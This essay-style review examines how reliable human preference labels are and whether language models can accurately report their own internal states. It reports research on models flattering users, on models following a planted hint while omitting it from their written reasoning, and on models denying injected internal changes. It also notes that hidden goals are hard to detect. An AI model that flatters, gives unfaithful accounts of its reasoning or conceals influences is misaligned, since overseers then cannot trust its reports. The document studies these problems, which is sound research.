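Wu's experiments do not show how many labels in real preference data are wrong. Workers made each choice before the swap, so missing the swap did not make the original choice wrong. The 91% rate of missed swaps is therefore not a label error rate. Ordinary annotation involves no swaps, and Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both responses on the screen. Wu also cites evidence that people given the face they did not choose may later come to prefer it, but that effect also depends on a swap.

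People can know what they prefer without knowing how they came to prefer it, so a false explanation does not show that the preference is false. They may even judge better when they do not have to itemise their reasons. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to assess legal work written by AI at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two pieces directly, their choices matched the intended order 67% of the time. Scores from a detailed checklist matched it 54% of the time and took more than twice as long to produce.

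A more direct test of the labels is to ask the same person the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared 75 pairs of responses, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If each person had a fixed preference and every label had the same independent chance of being wrong, 68% agreement would mean that about 20% of labels were wrong. That is above the rate that halved the margin in Wu's smaller model, but ten people are too few for a firm estimate, and Wu flipped labels in data that already contained errors.

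People were more consistent in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). Over three to five sessions, 404 people repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, they changed their answer to the same comparison 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some of these changes may reflect further thought rather than error.

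Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in existing datasets. In PRISM, which contains ratings of AI responses by 1,500 people from 75 countries, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. But PRISM participants rated several responses side by side, so the differences may partly reflect the other responses shown. In another dataset, one person gave a harmfulness score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

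Excluding the least consistent annotators from that second dataset changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency did not simply cancel out. The consistent annotators were not necessarily right, since someone who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent.

### Position, length and flattery

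The stocking experiment resembles annotation more closely than choice blindness does, because the position of the stockings affected the choice itself. The equivalent in preference data would be a label that depends on something the annotator would reject as a reason.

The order in which responses appear may matter little to human annotators. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, found no significant position preference in people, although GPT-4o favoured the later response. The AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first response on every criterion and in every language. Developers can randomise the order so that any position effect adds noise without favouring one type of response.

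Randomising the order doesn't control for length. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants to compare four models. Each additional 100 characters in a model's first response multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. Annotators in *Cheems* also favoured the longer response when the difference in length was moderate, but tended to favour the shorter one when the difference was very large.

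People might not disown this preference, however. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the PRISM ratings with what participants had earlier said they valued. The survey asked about qualities such as factuality and creativity, but not length. Of all the features measured, length was the most strongly associated with ratings, and participants' stated priorities did not predict how much weight they gave it. This resembles the stocking experiment, but participants gave length less weight if they had asked for shorter answers in other conversations, and more if they had asked for longer ones. Some people evidently knew what length they wanted, but the survey had not asked about it. A longer answer may also contain more information, whereas the stockings were identical.

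Chen and colleagues also found that the match between stated priorities and ratings depends on how researchers measure a quality. People who said they valued a quality did not reliably favour responses that scored higher on a simple text measure of it, such as the density of names and numbers for factuality, but they did favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on it. An apparent failure of self-knowledge can therefore come from a poor measure of the quality.

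Flattery is more likely to be an influence that people would reject. Kirk and colleagues had an AI model score responses from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery. Each extra point was associated with a human rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, even after they controlled for response length. Models trained on PRISM preferences scored half a point higher for sycophancy than models without that training, so the training amplified a trait that people rewarded. Presumably, few annotators would say they chose a response because it flattered them.

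Other influences are harder to classify as good or bad. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of clinicians' choices between medical answers than accuracy and harmlessness did. This is worrying if clinicians overlook dangerous errors in a polished answer, but clarity and completeness are also merits.

### What might help

Collecting several labels for each pair reduces random error. In the worked example, each label favours the better response 59% of the time, and a majority of five independent labels would favour it about 67% of the time. But extra labels do not remove a bias that annotators share. If annotators all lean towards longer responses, the majority label will favour length more reliably than a single label would. Repeating some questions can at least show which labels are unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend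 doing this for a small part of each dataset, though they accept that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent labels produces better reward models.

Clearer instructions can make annotators agree more. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) increased agreement by telling annotators to focus on major errors and omissions. But the trained annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) still found some pairs ambiguous, even though they followed a structured procedure. Annotators may also agree because they are applying the same rule, whether or not users would endorse it.

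Written rationales look like a poor check on preference data. Wu's workers had to explain every swapped choice, and their explanations for undetected swaps did not differ in length or timing from their genuine ones. Reading someone else's rationale can also change a person's judgment. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that rationales written by language models shifted people's ratings of how plausible an answer was.

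There is less evidence about deliberation. Wu suggests that annotators commit to explicit criteria before choosing, but did not test this, and the lawyers' poor results with checklists are a reason for caution. More time is not a reliable remedy either. In the kidney study, people who took longer gave less consistent answers even after Keswani and colleagues accounted for difficulty, though they may have taken longer because they were already unsure.

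Developers can also try to correct for a known bias during training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. In the experiments for *BA-DPO* (2026), correcting for length did not remove a bias towards a second attribute. A developer first has to decide which influences count as bias, and cannot do so from the labels alone, because an annotator who wants a thorough answer and one who is merely impressed by length will often choose the same response.

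## Whether language models can report on their own workings

The LessWrong writer Kaj Sotala used to assume that anything a language model wrote about its inner life was made up. In *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* (2025), an essay that links to Yvain's post, he gives four reasons he had for this. Models learn from human text, so they will claim feelings because people do. The claims also matched human experience too closely, as when Google's LaMDA claimed to meditate. Nothing about predicting text seemed to require feelings. And researchers had found that a model misdescribed how it did arithmetic.

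By December 2025 Sotala had come to think that some self-reports track real internal states, although models still confabulate. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, so a model must have internal states that lead it to refuse. In one case he describes, Anthropic's model Claude goes along with a romantic scene, stops at a kiss, and explains that it "got uncomfortable with the more detailed physical description". Something in the network presumably responded to that detail, so the report may be roughly true. Sotala thinks such a report can be more honest than an ethical argument, because Claude refused due to its training rather than because an argument persuaded it.

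Someone who has read Yvain might distrust language models' explanations of themselves because of how models learn to give them. Their training text is full of people describing how they add, choose and write, so a model can produce a similar description whatever it actually computed. This would hold even if every human explanation in the training text were true. A reader might also argue that models probably confabulate when they explain themselves because people do, but this analogy is weak because a language model works very differently from a brain.

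Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Two calculations ran in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other finding its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school. The blog post *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025) quotes the reply: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1". According to Sotala, later Claude models still answer this way. The reply resembles an explanation from a causal theory, since it describes how people usually add. A correct answer and a sensible account of it are therefore poor evidence of how a model reached the answer.

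Models can also leave out something that influenced them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers put a misleading hint in a prompt. The model followed the hint but never mentioned it in the reasoning it wrote before answering. Similarly, shoppers in the stocking experiment never gave position as a reason for their choice.

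### Predictions and preferences

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of the answers they would give to a prompt, without giving the answers. Each model predicted itself better than another model could. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) notes that the advantage was small and held only for short tasks. Binder and colleagues accept that a model could succeed by simulating itself. To predict whether its answer will start with a vowel, it could work out the answer and check the first letter. A model that does this may still be unable to report why it gives that answer.

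*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' reports of why they chose as they did. Adam Morris, who worked on it, also led the study of how people choose homes and films, which had a similar design. The researchers made up 100 agents, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes. For each agent, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The agent chose whichever option had the higher weighted total. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from 50 choices by each agent but never saw the weights.

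The researchers then had each model make new choices for the agents and used those choices to estimate the weights it was using. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report the weights. The reports correlated with the estimates at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were only .10 and −.01, so common sense does not explain the result. The models also could not have inferred the weights from their choices, because those choices were not in the conversations where they reported the weights.

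Further training on correct reports about half the agents raised the correlations for the other half to .74 and .75. It also raised the correlations for new agents, whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. Plunkett and colleagues consider the trained models about as accurate as the people in Morris's study. The comparison is loose, because Morris calculated a correlation for each person and averaged them, whereas the models' correlations pool the weights of many agents.

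These results give some reason to trust what a model says about its stable priorities, at least after training of this kind, but less reason to trust what it says about any single decision. Plunkett and colleagues accept that learning Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models a fact about Macbeth, which they later recalled without examining how they chose. They also did not test whether the training improves reports about anything other than such weights. Researchers can already estimate weights by watching a model choose, so self-reports would be most useful for processes they cannot measure.

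### Concepts inserted into a model

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude could detect and report changes he made to its internal state. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded Claude's activations when a prompt asked about a particular word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He used the difference as a representation of bread. He then told Claude that he might inject a thought, added this representation to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

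At the best injection strength and the best layer, or stage of processing, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer from its own words. The injections did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. A yes was therefore good evidence of an injection in this experiment, though a no was only weak evidence against one. When Lindsey did not explain the set-up and asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

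Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. He asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence about a crooked painting, but filled in "bread" as its answer himself. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude called it an accident. When he repeated the test but injected the representation of bread before the false answer, Claude said it had meant the word. It explained that the sentence came from a well-known short story, then backed away from that explanation. Injecting the representation after the false answer did not have this effect, so Claude seems to have consulted an earlier internal state. It can do this because a model's activations for earlier words remain available while it processes later ones.

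Claude's answer about whether it had meant the word depended on its internal state, but it invented its reason for choosing the word. Sotala sees the same pattern in people, who may know what they wanted but confabulate why.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test in large open-source models. The models could detect that something was unusual but could not reliably identify the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete things. A model that reports an injected thought about apples may therefore have detected a real injection but invented what the thought was about.

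Lindsey found the strongest effects in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, but among the others success did not closely follow capability, so it is hard to predict how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. First, the report must depend on information in the model's internal states that an outsider could not get from the same input (privileged access). This resembles the observer test, with a simple classifier in place of the human observer. Second, the report must come from a representation of another of the model's representations (second-order computation). A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number grew too large might usually be right without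 representing its activations as its own internal states.

Singh and colleagues applied the first condition to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. A model received sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then predicted the labels of new sentences. It did well, which seemed to show that it could detect its activations. But in one version of the task, a classifier given only the initial numerical codes for the words did as well or better. In another version, the labels corresponded to whether a sentence described something immoral. When Singh and colleagues made those labels unrelated to meaning, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always guessing the more common label.

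A second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, had the same weakness. Models had to predict how strongly they would hold to a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. They were right 42 to 54% of the time, compared with 50 to 57% for classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The models' success is therefore not evidence of introspection, although, as with human observers, similar accuracy does not rule it out.

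Lindsey's test meets the first condition, because nothing in the prompt reveals the injection. Singh and colleagues asked what the models were detecting. They had no access to Claude's activations, so they used open models. They also added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the models could also name the prompt as the source, Llama still tended to report an injection and scored near chance, while Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

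These models apparently noticed that something was odd without knowing its cause. Claude may do better. Lindsey found that it could copy a sentence while naming an unrelated concept he had injected over it, but he did not try misleading prompts like these. He also concedes that he has not directly shown the kind of second-order representation that Singh and colleagues require. That condition matters less for deciding whether to trust a report than whether the report is specific, meaning that the model gives it only when the state it describes is present.

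Comșa and Shanahan propose a definition that is easier to meet. A report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. In one of their two examples, both from Google's Gemini models, Gemini was asked to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It falsely claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, and the rest of its account most likely imitated what human writers say.

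In the second example, Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and judged whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, was high or low. At a low temperature it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high temperature it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence led to the answer.

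But anyone who read the sentences could have made the same guess, so the example fails the observer test. Lindsey's criteria also exclude it, because the model relied on its own output. By the lighter definition, even Yvain's robot would be introspecting whenever it guessed right about itself. Comșa and Shanahan acknowledge this, and their definition follows theories that people understand themselves much as they understand others. Reports of this kind can be accurate, but a reader learns little from them beyond what the output already shows.

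### When a model denies what it has detected

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model can carry information about a concept injected into it and still deny the injection. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about it. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a text explaining how models could access their earlier states and a summary of Lindsey's results, the probabilities rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. In the model's intermediate layers, the researchers found a strong signal near layer 60 of 64, which faded in the last few layers.

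The added text affected models differently. It cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen did about as well when the prompt falsely said the researchers had retrained it, so it apparently could not tell what they had done. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not claim to have shown second-order monitoring.

Training may teach models to deny such influences. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which removing internal directions associated with refusals raised one model's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. A model's statement that nothing influenced it is therefore weak evidence, especially if researchers have asked in only one way.

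### Reading the activations

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) examines which internal states Claude can report. For every word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. They call these patterns the J-space, which holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When they asked Claude to think of a sport, the pattern for "soccer" appeared before it answered. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby.

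This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers chose these patterns for their tendency to make Claude say the words. Lindsey's criteria exclude a similar case, in which someone stimulates neurons that drive a model to say "love" and it reports thinking about love. Another swap is more informative, because it changed an answer that depended on the swapped word. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8, but it answered 6 after the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". The J-space can therefore contain a step that the answer depends on, and Claude may be able to report that step.

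However, much of Claude's processing bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so its report no longer matched the information it was using to write. The addition example may have a similar explanation if simple sums also bypass the J-space.

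Researchers can also have another network describe a model's activations instead of asking the model itself. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do this with two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that description. During training, the first copy gets a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

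Šekrst and Geld object that a description can earn a high reward without being a true explanation. Suppose a description includes the claims that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the second claim could be false with little or no loss of reward. Anthropic's own results support this concern, because the rate of invented details stayed flat during training when it should have fallen if the reward strongly favoured truth.

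A better check is to change the model's internal state and see whether it behaves as the explanation predicts. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". After researchers replaced its internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The autoencoders' designers likewise treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods. Such checks are hardest where the truth matters most, such as when a model may have a hidden goal. Researchers in choice blindness experiments knew which photograph a participant had picked, but nobody has a similar record of a model's hidden goals unless they trained those goals into it.

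### Reports of experience

The accuracy of a model's reports about its internal states does not show whether it has experiences. Activations could cause an accurate report without the model feeling anything, and people misdescribe why they act even though they have experiences.

When Anthropic disabled the J-space, Claude's descriptions of what it was like to be itself became flatter and more mechanical. So did its descriptions of another person's experience in an imagined scene. The J-space therefore seems to support language about anyone's experience. Anthropic's work draws on global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when it enters a small channel shared across the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), a commentary on the research, adds that the theory requires a system to monitor itself, for example by detecting its errors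 and modelling what it does not know.

Sotala discusses an experiment in which Claude, GPT and Gemini models gave similar descriptions when asked about their current experience. The researchers thought role-play could not easily explain the similarity, because different companies had trained the models separately. Sotala doubts this, because all the models could have learned from similar descriptions by humans, such as meditators. Denials of experience are no more reliable. GPT-5.1 told Sotala that it had no inner experience, but added that its certainty came partly from safety training that penalises claims to be conscious. That explanation is also a self-report, and Sotala suspects it may partly reflect the model's tendency to agree with him.
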